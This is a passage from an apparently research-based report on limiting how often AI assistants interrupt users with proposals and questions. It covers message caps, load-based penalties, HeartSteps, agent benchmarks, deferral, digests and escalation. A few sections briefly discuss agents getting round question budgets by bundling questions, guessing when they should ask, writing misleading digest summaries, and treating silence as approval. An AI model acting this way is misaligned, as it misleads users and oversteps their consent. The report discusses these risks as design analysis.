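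To simplify the example, suppose each new proposal has a 20/30 chance of being minor and worth 1 minute, an 8/30 chance of being moderately useful and worth 10, and a 2/30 chance of being urgent and worth 60. If the assistant has one message left and one more proposal to come, keeping the message is worth the average value of a proposal:

(20/30) × 1 + (8/30) × 10 + (2/30) × 60 = 7.3 minutes

A proposal worth 10 minutes beats that, so the assistant should send it. If two more proposals are to come, the assistant can send the first if it is moderate or urgent, and otherwise wait for the second. Keeping the message is now worth

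(20/30) × 7.3 + (8/30) × 10 + (2/30) × 60 = 11.6 minutes

so a proposal worth 10 is no longer good enough. Repeating this calculation gives the other thresholds.

| Proposals still to come | Threshold with one message left | Threshold with two messages left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 17.8 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 23.2 | 9.9 |

Under a daily cap on messages, the threshold for sending a proposal rises each time the assistant uses a message and falls as the day runs out, whereas a fixed penalty per message keeps the threshold constant. Calculating the changing threshold requires a rough estimate of how many proposals to expect and how valuable they tend to be.

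### A price that rises with recent messages

A penalty can also depend on how much the agent has said lately. A simple version is

price = base + b × load

where the load goes up by 1 with each message and then fades. Take a base of 2 minutes, a b of 3 minutes, and a load that halves every hour. At 9:00 the load is 0 and the price is 2 minutes, so the assistant sends a proposal worth 5. By 9:20 the load has faded from 1 to 0.79, and the price is 2 + 3 × 0.79, or 4.4 minutes. The assistant sends a second proposal, worth 6, which brings the load to 1.79. At 9:40 the load is 1.42 and the price is 6.3, so a third proposal, also worth 6, has to wait. By 9:50 the price has dropped to 5.8, and the assistant can send it if it is still relevant.

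This penalty spaces out messages without blocking important ones. Even if the assistant wrote every 20 minutes all day, the penalty would level off at about 13.5 minutes, far below the value of reporting the cancelled flight. However, it does not guarantee a limit on the daily total. The assistant also did not take into account, when it sent the 9:20 message, that doing so would raise the penalty for the one at 9:40.

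### What HeartSteps found about spacing prompts

Mobile health researchers have worked on this problem for years. HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks to inactive people. In its first trial, 37 adults could receive a suggestion at any of five times a day for 42 days, and the app sent one 30% of the time, or about 1.5 a day. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) report in *Personalized HeartSteps* that suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the trial. People who had received many suggestions recently also seemed to respond less to the next one and to be less active afterwards.

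For a second, 90-day trial, the researchers had the app track load, a measure of how much it had recently sent. At each of the five daily decision times, the app multiplied the old load by 0.95 and added 1 if it had sent anything since the last decision. If the app sends nothing, the load takes nearly three days to halve. The researchers chose 0.95 partly because a slowly fading load helped explain how people responded in the first trial. If fatigue with an agent's proposals lasts as long, a daily cap that resets every morning will fail to account for much of it.

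Instead of using a fixed b, HeartSteps estimates each night how much another suggestion would reduce the person's later activity at each level of load. It compares this loss with the estimated extra steps in the half hour after a suggestion. Because both estimates are uncertain, the app sends a suggestion with a probability between 10% and 80%, so that it keeps learning. Liao and colleagues warn that an algorithm that considers only the immediate response may send too many suggestions, much as a platform that counts only immediate opens will always send another notification. According to *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the app also sends fewer suggestions to people who stop responding, to give them a break.

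HeartSteps also had to spread a daily budget over an unknown number of occasions. One kind of prompt is for moments when the person has been sitting, which the researchers define as taking fewer than 150 steps in 40 minutes. The day has 144 decision times, but nobody knows in the morning how many will fall while the person is sitting. If the number is 50 and the budget is 1.5 prompts, the app should send a prompt with a probability of 3% each time. A cautious assumption of 144 gives a probability of about 1% and only half a prompt on average. An assumption of 25 gives 6%, which uses up the whole budget about halfway through the 50 times.

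Liu, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Online Uniform Sampling*, start with a guess at the number of sitting moments and lower the probability of prompting each time the count passes the current guess. On data from the first HeartSteps trial, a version that also used a forecast range did better than both the cautious rule and an earlier method that relied on a single forecast. The earlier method could run out of budget even when its forecast was fairly accurate. *Personalizing Intervention Probabilities By Pooling* (2018) suggests using other people's data to predict how many suitable moments remain in the day for new users, about whom an app knows little.

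A larger trial suggests that adapting to people's responses has a real but small effect. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* compared the daily steps of 7,711 people. One group's app used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and learns from the results. In the first month this group walked 6,282 steps a day, over 220 more than any of the three comparison groups. In the second month its lead fell to about 130 to 150 steps. The step counts do not separate the effect of better spacing from that of better messages.

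HeartSteps' measure of load is easier to apply to an agent than its even spacing of prompts. HeartSteps can reasonably give every moment when a user is sitting the same chance of a prompt, because its walking suggestions are much alike. An agent's proposals differ greatly in value, so one about a cancelled flight should have a higher chance of being shown than one about a newsletter.

### Agents with one, two or three questions to ask

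*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed test of caps on AI agents. It tested eight language models on 382 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another model played the customer, who began with a vague request such as "Find me milks & creams" and revealed details only when asked. The cap covered optional questions, including clarifications, unnecessary confirmations and requests to respond to a suggestion. Exchanges that company policy required, such as checking the customer's identity, did not count. Once an agent reached its cap, the test software refused further optional questions and told it to carry on with what it knew.

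Because a count treats all questions alike, Zhang and colleagues also had a language model score each one for readability, from 0 to 20, and for value, from 0 to 10. A question has high value if the task needs the answer, the customer can supply it, and the agent cannot find it in the conversation or with its tools. The attention cost of a question is

cost = 1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

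and the cost of a conversation is the sum over its questions. A clear, useful question about the customer's size might score 18 for readability and 9 for value, and so cost 1 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 1.2 units. An equally clear but pointless question with a value of 2 would cost 1.9. No question can cost more than 3.

To check the formula, two people compared pairs of conversations without seeing the scores. In 60 pairs with equal numbers of questions, they judged the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties. The value score alone matched their choices 74% of the time, and readability alone 57%, little better than chance. Pointless questions seem to tire people more than badly written ones, although readability varied little within these pairs. The two people judged transcripts of other conversations, and the researchers had selected pairs with clearly different costs.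 The result is good evidence that the formula ranks conversations sensibly, but not that a cost of 4 is twice as tiring as a cost of 2.

With no cap, agents asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per task. Caps reduced attention cost a great deal.

| Cap | Cut in attention cost | Total reward kept | Share kept of what asking added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
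| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Total reward, a score for how well the agent did the task, understates how much of the benefit of asking questions is lost under a cap. Agents that asked no optional questions scored 35.4 out of 100, and unlimited asking raised this to 49.4. A cap of one lowered the score to 42.3, which is 86% of the uncapped total but keeps only about half of the 14 points that questions had added.

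Even so, the questions that the caps removed were worth less than average. Those beyond a cap of three had added 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, compared with 3.5 for the average model's questions overall. That cap is worthwhile only for someone who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention. This break-even rate serves the same purpose as the 11 minutes in the example of 30 proposals.

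The right cap also depends on the task. In online shopping, a cap of one kept 93% of the gain from asking, partly because one message could ask about several preferences. In the other three domains, it kept between 20% and 35%. In a separate test on research tasks, caps of one to eight questions reduced attention use by only 16% and reward by 3.1 points. This was no improvement if a unit of attention is worth three points.

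### Choosing which questions to ask

Telling agents to ask sparingly and concisely had a weak effect. They asked somewhat less, and attention cost fell by 16%, but reward also fell by 2.4 points. Reward per unit of attention cost stayed about the same, so the agents were no better at choosing which questions to ask.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted the value-of-information method that Dong and colleagues had used with more success. Before asking a question, the agent estimated how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about what the customer wanted, and asked only if the reduction was large enough. This raised attention cost by 4% and lowered reward by 2 points, partly because the check applied only to clarifications and let some rejected questions through after two revisions. A follow-up with three GPT models used a strict check and added a cap, but these agents still scored 4.6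 points lower than agents with only a cap at equal attention cost. The agents' estimates of a question's worth did not correlate with the judge's scores. This version rewarded any reduction in uncertainty, but knowing more about a customer does not always help with the task.

Checking questions against memory worked better. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a record of everything the customer had said and a summary of what the agents' tools had found. A second call to the same model then approved, rewrote or blocked each question. With the same cap, this reduced demand on the customer's attention by another 13% and reward by only 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Without the memory, reviewing questions lowered reward for the same demand on attention, because the reviewing model had no record of what the customer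 had already answered. The review added about eight seconds of computing time per conversation.

Results varied more between models than between most of these methods. With no cap, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 each gained between 7 and 8 points of reward per unit of attention, and no other model gained more than 3.3. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over asking none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If each unit of attention is worth three points, the three most efficient models did best with a cap of two or three, and the other five with a cap of one. A model that chooses its questions well should therefore have a larger budget, and a developer who upgrades an agent's model should reconsider its cap.

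These tests used only simulated customers, and the results depended on how the customers behaved. With a cap of one, reviewing questions against memory raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points when customers were guarded, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions. Nobody knows which kind of customer is more realistic.

The agents were also asking about tasks that the customer had just requested, so the customer was already focused on the task and the questions didn't interrupt anything. An unrequested proposal may arrive in the middle of other work, so the formula's flat penalty of 1 per message would have to rise when the user is busy. The evidence supports trying small caps on proposals, but the percentages in the table probably won't be the same for them.

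### Charging for questions during training

Developers can also build the price into the model. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning on programming and research tasks. A simulated user gave the agent a vague version of a request and kept the full version private. The agent's reward was the sum of a task score, a score for following the user's preferences about questions, such as "one at a time", and a score for the questions themselves:

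- a bonus of 0.05 if all the questions were low-effort, meaning that the user could answer them from the full request
- a charge of 0.1 for each medium-effort question, which the user had to think about but could not answer
- a charge of 0.5 for each high-effort question, which the user could answer only by doing extra work, such as reading code.

The highest task score is 1, and a high-effort question is worth asking only if it raises the expected task score by more than 0.5. But the training formula treats any negative total as zero, so an agent that fails the task completely receives no further penalty for also asking ten high-effort questions.

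With the charges, agents asked far fewer questions, but a larger share of them were good. In early experiments, agents with no bonus or charge asked 4.65 questions per task, of which 51% were good. With charges alone they asked 0.81, of which 90% were good, and adding the bonus raised these figures to 1.10 and 93%. The number of good questions per task still fell, from 2.39 with no bonus or charge to 0.72 with charges alone and 1.02 with both.

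In the main experiments, agents trained with the question score asked fewer questions and did slightly better on both kinds of task than agents trained without it. Sun and colleagues think that agents with no reason to be selective ask low-quality questions and neglect whatever is blocking their progress.

The simulated user was an imperfect proxy for real users' effort. Thirty-three people with programming experience rated the trained agent 3.75 overall after working with it, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. In 79% of sessions, they thought it asked about the right number of questions. Yet it asked more high-effort questions than either the untrained model or GPT-5, even though training penalized them heavily. Some participants complained that its questions were generic or that it repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail.

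Other work tries to reward better questions directly. In training, *IntentRL* (2026) penalises questions that only restate what the user has already said. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a reward for each question based on how much the user's reply raises the estimated probability of the correct answer. A separate, fixed model makes this estimate, so the agent cannot raise its reward by changing how its questions are scored. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) returns to one point in a recorded task, tries eight different questions there, and runs each version to the end to see which question helped most. The improvement came from the content of the questions rather than their number.

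Rewarding an agent for gathering information does not by itself protect the user's time. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) describes a reward for any question whose answer reveals something missing from the original request, so a question that takes the user five seconds to answer can receive the same reward as one that takes an hour. Sun and colleagues' penalties address this, but their size is fixed before anyone uses the agent. The agent's owner can lower a cap on a busy day but can't easily change a preference trained into the model.

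### How agents get round or misspend a budget

An agent limited to a few messages can put more into each one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 53% of optional messages contained more than one question when there was no cap, and 64% did with a cap of one. But the average rose only from about 1.9 questions per message to 2.1. With the cap, agents sent 70% fewer messages and asked 68% fewer separate questions, so bundling offset little of the reduction. An agent trained to stay within a cap might learn to bundle much more. The attention-cost formula offers limited protection because it assigns at most 3 units to a message, even one with five questions. A designer can count each request separately, but this also penalises an agent for sensibly putting two related questions together.

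Agents may also treat a cap as an allowance. In the shopping tasks, agents capped at three questions used 10% more human attention than agents with no cap, apparently because telling them they had three questions encouraged them to ask. A designer can enforce a cap without announcing it, but then the agent can't save its messages for the most important matters.

Poor timing wastes messages too. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) analyses a trial in which an app reminded 69 people to brush their teeth at times they had chosen. For the average participant, 47% of the reminders arrived after they had brushed. Capping the number of reminders would not have changed that share. An agent with a cap can also use its last message shortly before something urgent happens, so designers may keep a separate reserve for urgent messages.

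Limits can suppress questions that an agent needs to ask. Each shopping task in *Ask Less, Ask Better* hid about seven of the customer's requirements. Agents discovered only 31% of them without a cap, 28% with a cap, and 23% when they also reviewed their questions against memory. The reviewing model often mistook the options on a product page for the customer's choice, so it might block a question about waist size because the page listed the available sizes. When Zhang and colleagues required a specific reason for blocking a question, three GPT models scored 5.2 points higher. The judge's value scores did not reflect this problem because they covered only the questions that agents asked. Tests of a budget therefore also need to count what the agent failed to find out.

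The most serious failure is that an agent acts when it should have asked, which becomes more likely as the penalty for asking rises. Scoring rules can add to this risk. *π-BENCH* (2026), a test of personal assistants, gives an agent the same credit for correctly inferring an unstated wish as for asking about it. That is reasonable for a file-naming convention the user has followed for weeks. But if a developer trained an agent on this score and also penalized questions, the agent would learn to guess more often, and a wrong guess about a payment would lose no more credit than a wrong guess about a file name.

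Sun and colleagues partly guard against this when they evaluate agents. If an agent answers a vague request wrongly without asking anything, they count the session as high-effort, because the user has to find and correct the mistake. Zhang and colleagues' caps are safer in another way, because they exempt the confirmations that company policy requires, so an agent cannot skip one to save a message. A personal agent's cap should likewise exempt approval requests for actions such as payments. However, Zhang and colleagues' agents made between three and four exempt requests per task, more than the number of optional questions they asked with no cap. When the researchers added one unit of cost for each exempt request, the savings from caps of one, two and three fell to 38%, 27% and 17%.

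## Holding proposals back and grouping them into digests

An agent that has decided a proposal is worth sending can still choose when to deliver it. It can hold the proposal until the person is less busy, or collect several and send them together. Either way, the person gets fewer or milder interruptions but sees the proposals later.

### Immediate, negotiated, mediated and scheduled

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes four ways to time interruptions. With immediate interruption, the person has to deal with a message as soon as it arrives. With negotiated interruption, the computer announces the message and the person decides when, or whether, to open it. With mediated interruption, a program estimates how busy the person is and picks when to interrupt. With scheduled interruption, messages come only at fixed times,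 such as every 15 minutes. A daily digest is a form of scheduled interruption.

McFarlane compared the methods on 36 people, most of them university students. They played a game in which they moved stretcher-bearers back and forth to catch people jumping from a building and bounce each one three times to safety. When a question appeared, it hid the game, and players had to match shapes by colour or form while the jumpers kept falling unseen. Each round of four and a half minutes contained 59 jumpers and 80 questions. In the negotiated version, a brief flash announced each question and players pressed a key to open it. The mediated version held questions back while several jumpers were in the air, and the scheduled version released questions every 25 seconds.

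Players saved the most jumpers with the negotiated version and the fewest with the scheduled one. But in both versions they answered questions late and left more unanswered. With immediate interruption, they answered fastest but gave more wrong answers and made more mistaken key presses. McFarlane recommends negotiation, or immediate interruption when even small delays matter.

The game probably makes scheduled delivery look worse than it would be in an office. About seven questions piled up between releases, and players had to answer them all before they could see the game again. Unlike the game, a half-finished spreadsheet doesn't get worse while its owner reads a digest.

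Negotiation was the first choice of 17 players, but each of the other methods was the first choice of five to seven, so a designer who offers only one method will displease many people.

### Waiting until the person is free

Bounded deferral is mediated interruption with a time limit. If the person is busy when a message arrives, the agent holds it until they are free or the limit runs out.

How well holding proposals back works depends on how soon busy people become free. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, examined three working days of records from 113 colleagues at Microsoft. Each person had set rules that defined when they were busy, based on their computer activity and whether anyone was talking nearby. The records contained 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two.

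The average message would wait somewhat longer than this suggests, because a message that arrives at random is more likely to land in a long busy spell than a short one. Its average wait is

(mean² + standard deviation²) / (2 × mean)

With the reported mean of 43 seconds and standard deviation of 52, that comes to about 53 seconds, still a short time. A bigger concern is that these people may not really have been free. Someone whose rules count word processing as busy is counted as free after switching to a browser, even to look up a fact for the same document.

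Horvitz and colleagues also compared a week of two coworkers' email with their busy and free times. If every email had set off an alert, holding each alert for up to four minutes would have cut the number that arrived at busy times from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. These are calculations from logs, so they don't show whether either person would have worked better.

The best time limit depends on what the delay costs. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, let c be the cost of interrupting a busy person, f(t) the loss from seeing the message after a delay of t, and g(t) the probability that the person is still busy by then. With a limit of t, the expected cost is

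W(t) = (c + f(t)) × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × (−g′(s)) ds

The first part covers a person who stays busy until the limit, and so suffers both the delay and the interruption. The integral covers a person who becomes free sooner, at time s, and loses only what the delay costs. From this it follows that waiting a little longer pays as long as

loss per minute of delay < c × chance per minute of becoming free

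Suppose an interruption wastes 5 minutes of a busy person's time, and the person has a 10% chance of becoming free in any given minute. The agent should hold a message while each minute of delay loses the person less than half a minute (10% of 5 minutes). If the loss per minute and the chance of becoming free both stay constant, the agent should either interrupt at once or wait until the person is free, with no time limit.

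A limit is useful when delay suddenly starts to matter. In the invented example of the cancelled flight, if the person needs to hear by 11:50 to get the replacement seat, the assistant can wait for a free moment until then and interrupt if none has come. But if there is even a 1% chance each minute that the airline gives the seat away early, the assistant should write immediately, because the seat is worth 70 minutes to this person and each minute of delay loses 0.7 minutes on average.

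### Natural breaks and the Oasis system

Busy people also have moments when an interruption does less harm, such as when they finish a paragraph. Psychologists call the boundary between two units of activity a breakpoint, and people who watch the same activity largely agree on where the breakpoints are. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes a program that finds breakpoints automatically and delivers notifications at them.

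Oasis distinguishes three sizes of breakpoint. For a programmer, a fine breakpoint might be switching from editing code to compiling it, a medium one might be moving to another file in the same project, and a coarse one might be switching from programming to a music player. The researchers recorded people at work, had observers mark the breakpoints, and trained Oasis's statistical models to recognise the computer activity around them. Every few seconds, Oasis checks the last 30 seconds of activity. It can detect coarse breakpoints from general activity such as mouse movements and window changes, but it needs an add-on inside each application to detect the smaller ones.

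To notify the person, a program sends Oasis a request with the size of breakpoint to wait for and a maximum wait. An email program might request the next medium breakpoint within 300 seconds. If none comes in time, Oasis delivers the notification anyway. A program can also request the coarsest breakpoint within the time allowed. If Oasis then detects a medium breakpoint with 50 seconds left, it checks past records for how often a coarse breakpoint followed a medium one within 50 seconds. It keeps waiting if that share is high enough, and otherwise delivers the notification.

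An earlier report, *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007), tested this kind of scheduling. People felt less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications came at breakpoints than when they came immediately. The models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling their sizes apart, so a message meant for a coarse breakpoint may well arrive at a fine one. The best breakpoint size also depended on the message's content. A message about an error in the code someone is editing is useful at the next small pause, while a reminder about a talk can wait until they have finished programming.

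Phones can detect breaks too. In *Snooze! Investigating the User-Defined Deferral of Mobile Notifications*, Weber, Voit and colleagues mention a large study that added breakpoint detection to a popular Android app. People responded to the delayed notifications sooner. An assistant that sees only mail and calendar can wait for the end of a meeting, but it cannot tell when someone has finished a paragraph.

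### How often to send a digest

An agent that sends thirty proposals separately interrupts the user thirty times, even if it times each one well. Holding proposals and grouping them into a digest, a single message, reduces the number of interruptions, but longer gaps between digests mean longer delays for the proposals.

Suppose proposals arrive steadily at a rate of r per hour and the agent sends a digest every T hours. Let c be the cost of one interruption and d the cost of delaying one proposal by one hour. One digest every T hours costs c/T per hour in interruptions. Each digest contains rT proposals, which have waited T/2 hours on average, so the delay costs d × rT × T/2 per digest, or rdT/2 per hour. The total cost per hour is

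c/T + rdT/2

A longer interval reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + rd/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c / (rd))

In the invented example, 30 proposals arrive over ten hours, so r is 3. If each interruption loses 5 minutes, and each hour a proposal waits is as bad as losing 0.3 minutes, the best interval is √(10/0.9), or about 3.3 hours. That gives three digests, at 11:20, 14:40 and 18:00.

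| Messages in the day | Cost of interruptions | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, each sent at once | 150 min | 0 min | 150 min |
| 10 digests | 50 min | 4.5 min | 54.5 min |
| 4 digests | 20 min | 11.3 min | 31.3 min |
| 3 digests | 15 min | 15 min | 30 min |
| 2 digests | 10 min | 22.5 min | 32.5 min |
| 1 digest | 5 min | 45 min | 50 min |

c doesn't include the time to read each item. If the person reads all 30 proposals at a minute each, that adds half an hour to every row and doesn't change which row is best.

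A designer doesn't need to get the interval exactly right, since two or four digests are at most 8% worse than three. Because of the square root, doubling c lengthens the best interval by only about 40%. But estimates of c differ by far more than a factor of two. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which one notification disrupted concentration for about seven seconds. The best interval is half an hour if c is seven seconds, and more than seven hours if c is the 23 minutes that office workers stayed away from interrupted work. The five-minute value of c is a guess between the two.

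The formula also treats every proposal alike. If the assistant drops the 20 minor proposals and sends the two urgent ones at once, only eight remain for the digest. With the same c and d, the best interval rises to about six and a half hours. The total loss is 16 minutes a day with two digests and 17 with one, so a single digest is almost as good.

### Experiments with batches and silence

Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, tested batching on 237 smartphone users in India. After an ordinary first week, an app controlled their notifications for two weeks. One group received notifications as usual, another every hour, a third at 9:00, 15:00 and 21:00, and the last not at all. Everyone could still open their apps to look for messages, and each evening they answered questions about their day.

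People who got their notifications in three batches a day unlocked their phones about 35% less often than those who got them as usual. On scales from 1 to 7, they also reported better concentration (5.2 compared with 4.6), higher productivity (4.9 compared with 4.4) and less stress (2.4 compared with 2.8). The paper's abstract lists "lower productivity" among the effects of batching, but its table of results shows the opposite. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted and had no other clear effect.

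The group without notifications felt the least interrupted, but they concentrated no better than people with ordinary notifications and were more anxious. Fitz and colleagues conclude that a few batches a day keep the benefits of notifications while avoiding much of the harm. That conclusion is a little generous, because people with three batches (3.6) worried about missing important notifications about as much as people with none (3.5), and more than people with ordinary notifications (2.7), although the worry did not make them clearly more anxious overall.

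The study also compared more than 20 outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The researchers excluded another 108 participants who completed too few surveys.

*Beyond the Buzz*, a later trial with 205 people by Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues, found that when people turned notifications off for a week, there was no change in how often they checked their phones, how long they used them, or how productive or distracted they felt. This casts doubt on how much notifications drive phone use. Fear of missing out rose here too. The trial did not test batches, but it adds to the evidence that turning notifications off does little good on its own.

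Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, asked 124 adults to check email three times a day for one week, with alerts off, and as often as they could in another. People checked about five times a day in the limited week and 13 times a day in the other. Daily stress was slightly lower in the limited week (1.46 compared with 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4). Looking back on each week as a whole, though, people rated both as equally stressful, and they felt no more productive in either. They reported handling about the same amount of email in roughly 20% less time in the limited week, according to the researchers' newspaper article *Stop Checking Email So Often*.

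Kushlev and Dunn recruited people who got a lot of email and had some freedom in when to read it. They caution that the result may not apply to people who need constant updates, such as stockbrokers, and that the effect on stress could be due to chance because they measured so many outcomes.

Alerts also tell people what is going on, even when they don't respond. In *Notifications and Awareness*, Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computer use of 20 Microsoft employees for a week with email alerts and a week without. With alerts on, most people switched to their email immediately for only about a quarter of the alerts. The sender and subject line often showed that a message could wait. Without alerts, 12 people opened their email program less often and eight opened it more, apparently to make up for what they were missing. One person got more done but forgot to check, and then had "a ton of email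 to catch up on". Of the 18 who answered a survey, 17 wanted their alerts back, including some who knew they worked better without them.

### Daily briefings from an AI assistant

The morning briefing that Anthropic promises with Duet is a daily digest. None of these experiments tested an AI assistant's briefing or a single daily batch. The calculation for the invented example suggests that one batch a day is enough if the agent filters out minor proposals and has another way to deliver urgent ones. If the agent puts all 30 proposals in the briefing, the person loses 20 minutes more with one briefing a day than with three.

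People may still worry while they wait for a briefing, because an agent that reads their mail could be holding back messages from friends and colleagues who expect a reply.

The agent can reduce that worry by combining the briefing with negotiated interruption. It can keep a list of held proposals that the person can open at any time, and show the number waiting without a sound or pop-up. That gives people some of the awareness that Iqbal and Horvitz's participants missed, though some people will probably keep checking the list. The person should also be able to change the briefing times. Fitz and colleagues suspect their participants became anxious partly because they could not override the app.

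On a day with nothing to propose, the agent can send a one-line briefing that lists what it checked, so the person knows it is still working.

### Expired proposals and overlong digests

In the invented example, the three digests are in time for only one of the two urgent matters. The flight cancelled at 11:10 goes into the 11:20 digest, which leaves 40 minutes to take the seat. But the client who writes at 15:30 wants the contract back by 17:00, and the next digest is at 18:00. The formula doesn't account for this because it adds the same penalty for each hour of delay and doesn't include deadlines.

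An agent should therefore record when each proposal stops being useful. If a proposal would expire before the next digest, the agent should send the digest early or [deliver that proposal separately](#).

The agent also needs to check the facts again just before sending a digest, because a price or a free slot in someone's calendar may have changed since the morning. If a proposal has expired and the person lost something as a result, the digest should mention it so that they can shorten the interval between digests or change what counts as urgent.

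People's habits in postponing notifications suggest how long a proposal can wait. Weber and colleagues released an Android app that let people "snooze" a notification until a time they chose, and studied 295 users over a year. People mostly snoozed notifications until later the same day or the next morning, and rarely for more than two days. An agent could hold a proposal for up to two days by default, then drop it or check whether it still makes sense. But the snoozed notifications were mainly about other people and events, and a suggestion to compare insurance prices may stay useful for weeks.

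Digests can also grow too long. If there are three a day, each contains about ten proposals, and a single daily digest contains 30. The clinicians became less likely to accept each reminder as the number per visit rose, so the tenth item in a digest may get little thought. By contrast, some of McFarlane's players seemed to feel responsible for every question they saw once they opened the queue, and they kept going until it was empty while the game continued unattended.

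The formula can take length into account. Suppose a digest with n items costs an extra 0.05 × n² minutes because people tire or lose track, which is 5 minutes for ten items. The total cost per hour becomes

c/T + (rd/2 + 0.05r²) × T

and the best interval in the example falls from 3.3 hours to about 2.4, or roughly four digests a day. Dropping the minor proposals would help more, since it shortens every digest without adding any interruptions.

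### Misleading summaries and "approve all"

To fit ten proposals into a digest, an agent has to reduce each to a line or two, and people will often decide from that alone. The Microsoft employees judged emails by subject lines the senders had written, and in a digest, the agent seeking approval also writes the summary. A summary like "Renew the design software" may be accurate and still mislead if the price has doubled or the new contract runs for three years.

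The safest remedy is to copy the facts that matter for the decision, such as the amount, recipient and deadline, from the source instead of paraphrasing them. A link to the original email lets the person check the rest. A proposal that needs more than a few lines of explanation should have its own message.

A button that approves the whole digest makes these mistakes worse. Suppose each of ten proposals has a 95% chance of being what the person wants, independently of the others. The chance that they want all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of the time the button approves at least one unwanted action. That action could be as minor as archiving a newsletter or as serious as signing a contract. Proposals can also conflict. Moving either of two meetings to 15:00 may be sensible, but approving both moves creates a clash.

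A designer can limit the damage from approving ten different actions with one press, whether or not that press [counts as consent](#) to all of them.

One approval can safely cover a group of similar actions that are easy to undo, such as archiving eight newsletters, as long as the person can see the list and remove items. Payments, contracts and messages sent in the person's name should each need separate approval. Proposals the person doesn't answer should lapse, because treating silence as a yes would let the agent approve its own proposals.

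## Urgency levels, escalation and competing agents

A contract due at 17:00 can't wait for a digest at 18:00, so an agent that groups its proposals must also identify the ones to send sooner. Most systems do this by giving each message an urgency level. The level is useful only if it has a definite meaning, and the most practical one is the loss that waiting would cause.

### Urgency, importance and confidence

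An important task can be less urgent than a trivial one. Writing a will can usually wait a week without harm, but feeding a parking meter that runs out in ten minutes can't wait. Engineers who design factory alarms often blur importance and urgency. exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight*, for example, defines an alarm's priority as the "relative importance assigned to an alarm to indicate the urgency of response".

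Urgency also differs from how sure the agent is. An assistant may be 99% sure that someone wants to leave a mailing list and only 50% sure that an email about a cancelled flight is genuine, yet the flight deserves attention first. The two estimates combine as

expected loss from waiting = probability that the agent is right × loss from waiting if it is right

If the flight is worth 70 minutes to the person and they would lose it by waiting, the expected loss is 35 minutes. For the mailing list, the expected loss is close to zero.

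If an agent waits instead of interrupting, the loss depends on when the person would see the message and how long they need to act. The British safety regulator HSE, in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, tells plants to set alarms early enough for operators to finish responding before the problem gets worse. An agent can likewise count back from the deadline to decide when to send a message.

### From a log entry to a second person

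Escalation means moving a message to a more intrusive channel, or to another person, as its urgency grows. Suppose an airline emails at 9:10 offering to move tomorrow's 6:40 flight to a more convenient time for free if the person accepts by 15:00. Accepting takes about five minutes. The assistant sends digests at 11:20, 14:40 and 18:00.

| Time | What the assistant does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
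| 9:10 | Logs the offer and its deadline, without a message | A digest will go out in good time |
| 11:20 | Puts the offer at the top of the digest | The offer is still open |
| 13:00 | Sends an ordinary alert at the next natural break | No answer, and the next digest would leave only 20 minutes |
| 14:00 | Sends an alert that gets past the phone's quiet settings | No answer, and an hour left |
| 14:30 | Writes to a second contact | No answer, and the owner named this contact for travel matters |
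| 15:00 | Stops, and notes the lapsed offer in the 18:00 digest | Nobody answered |

If nobody answers, the person keeps the 6:40 flight. The assistant should not accept the offer for them, because silence is not agreement, unless they have set a standing rule that allows free flight changes. Any answer, including "no thanks", should end the escalation at whatever step it comes. If refusing isn't easy, the assistant cannot tell whether a silent person has decided against the new flight or hasn't seen the offer.

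The assistant should time each step by the deadline and take only as many steps as the value at stake justifies. Say the new flight would save the person an hour, and the 14:00 alert would raise the chance of an answer in time from 20% to 70%. The alert would then save the person 30 minutes on average, more than the five minutes an interruption might waste. For an offer worth only eight minutes, the same alert would save four minutes on average, less than the interruption might waste, so the assistant should let the offer lapse.

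Writing to a second contact takes up the attention of someone who may have no interest in the matter, and it reveals the owner's travel plans. The contact may also lack the authority to accept. The owner should settle in advance who the contact is, what they may see, and whether they may decide or only pass the message on.

### Phones, control rooms and on-call engineers

Apple's *Managing notifications* describes four urgency levels for phone notifications other than calls and messages. Passive and active notifications wait if the user has scheduled a summary or switched on a Focus, a period in which the phone filters alerts. Time-sensitive notifications arrive immediately in either case. Critical notifications do too, and they also make a sound when the phone is on silent.

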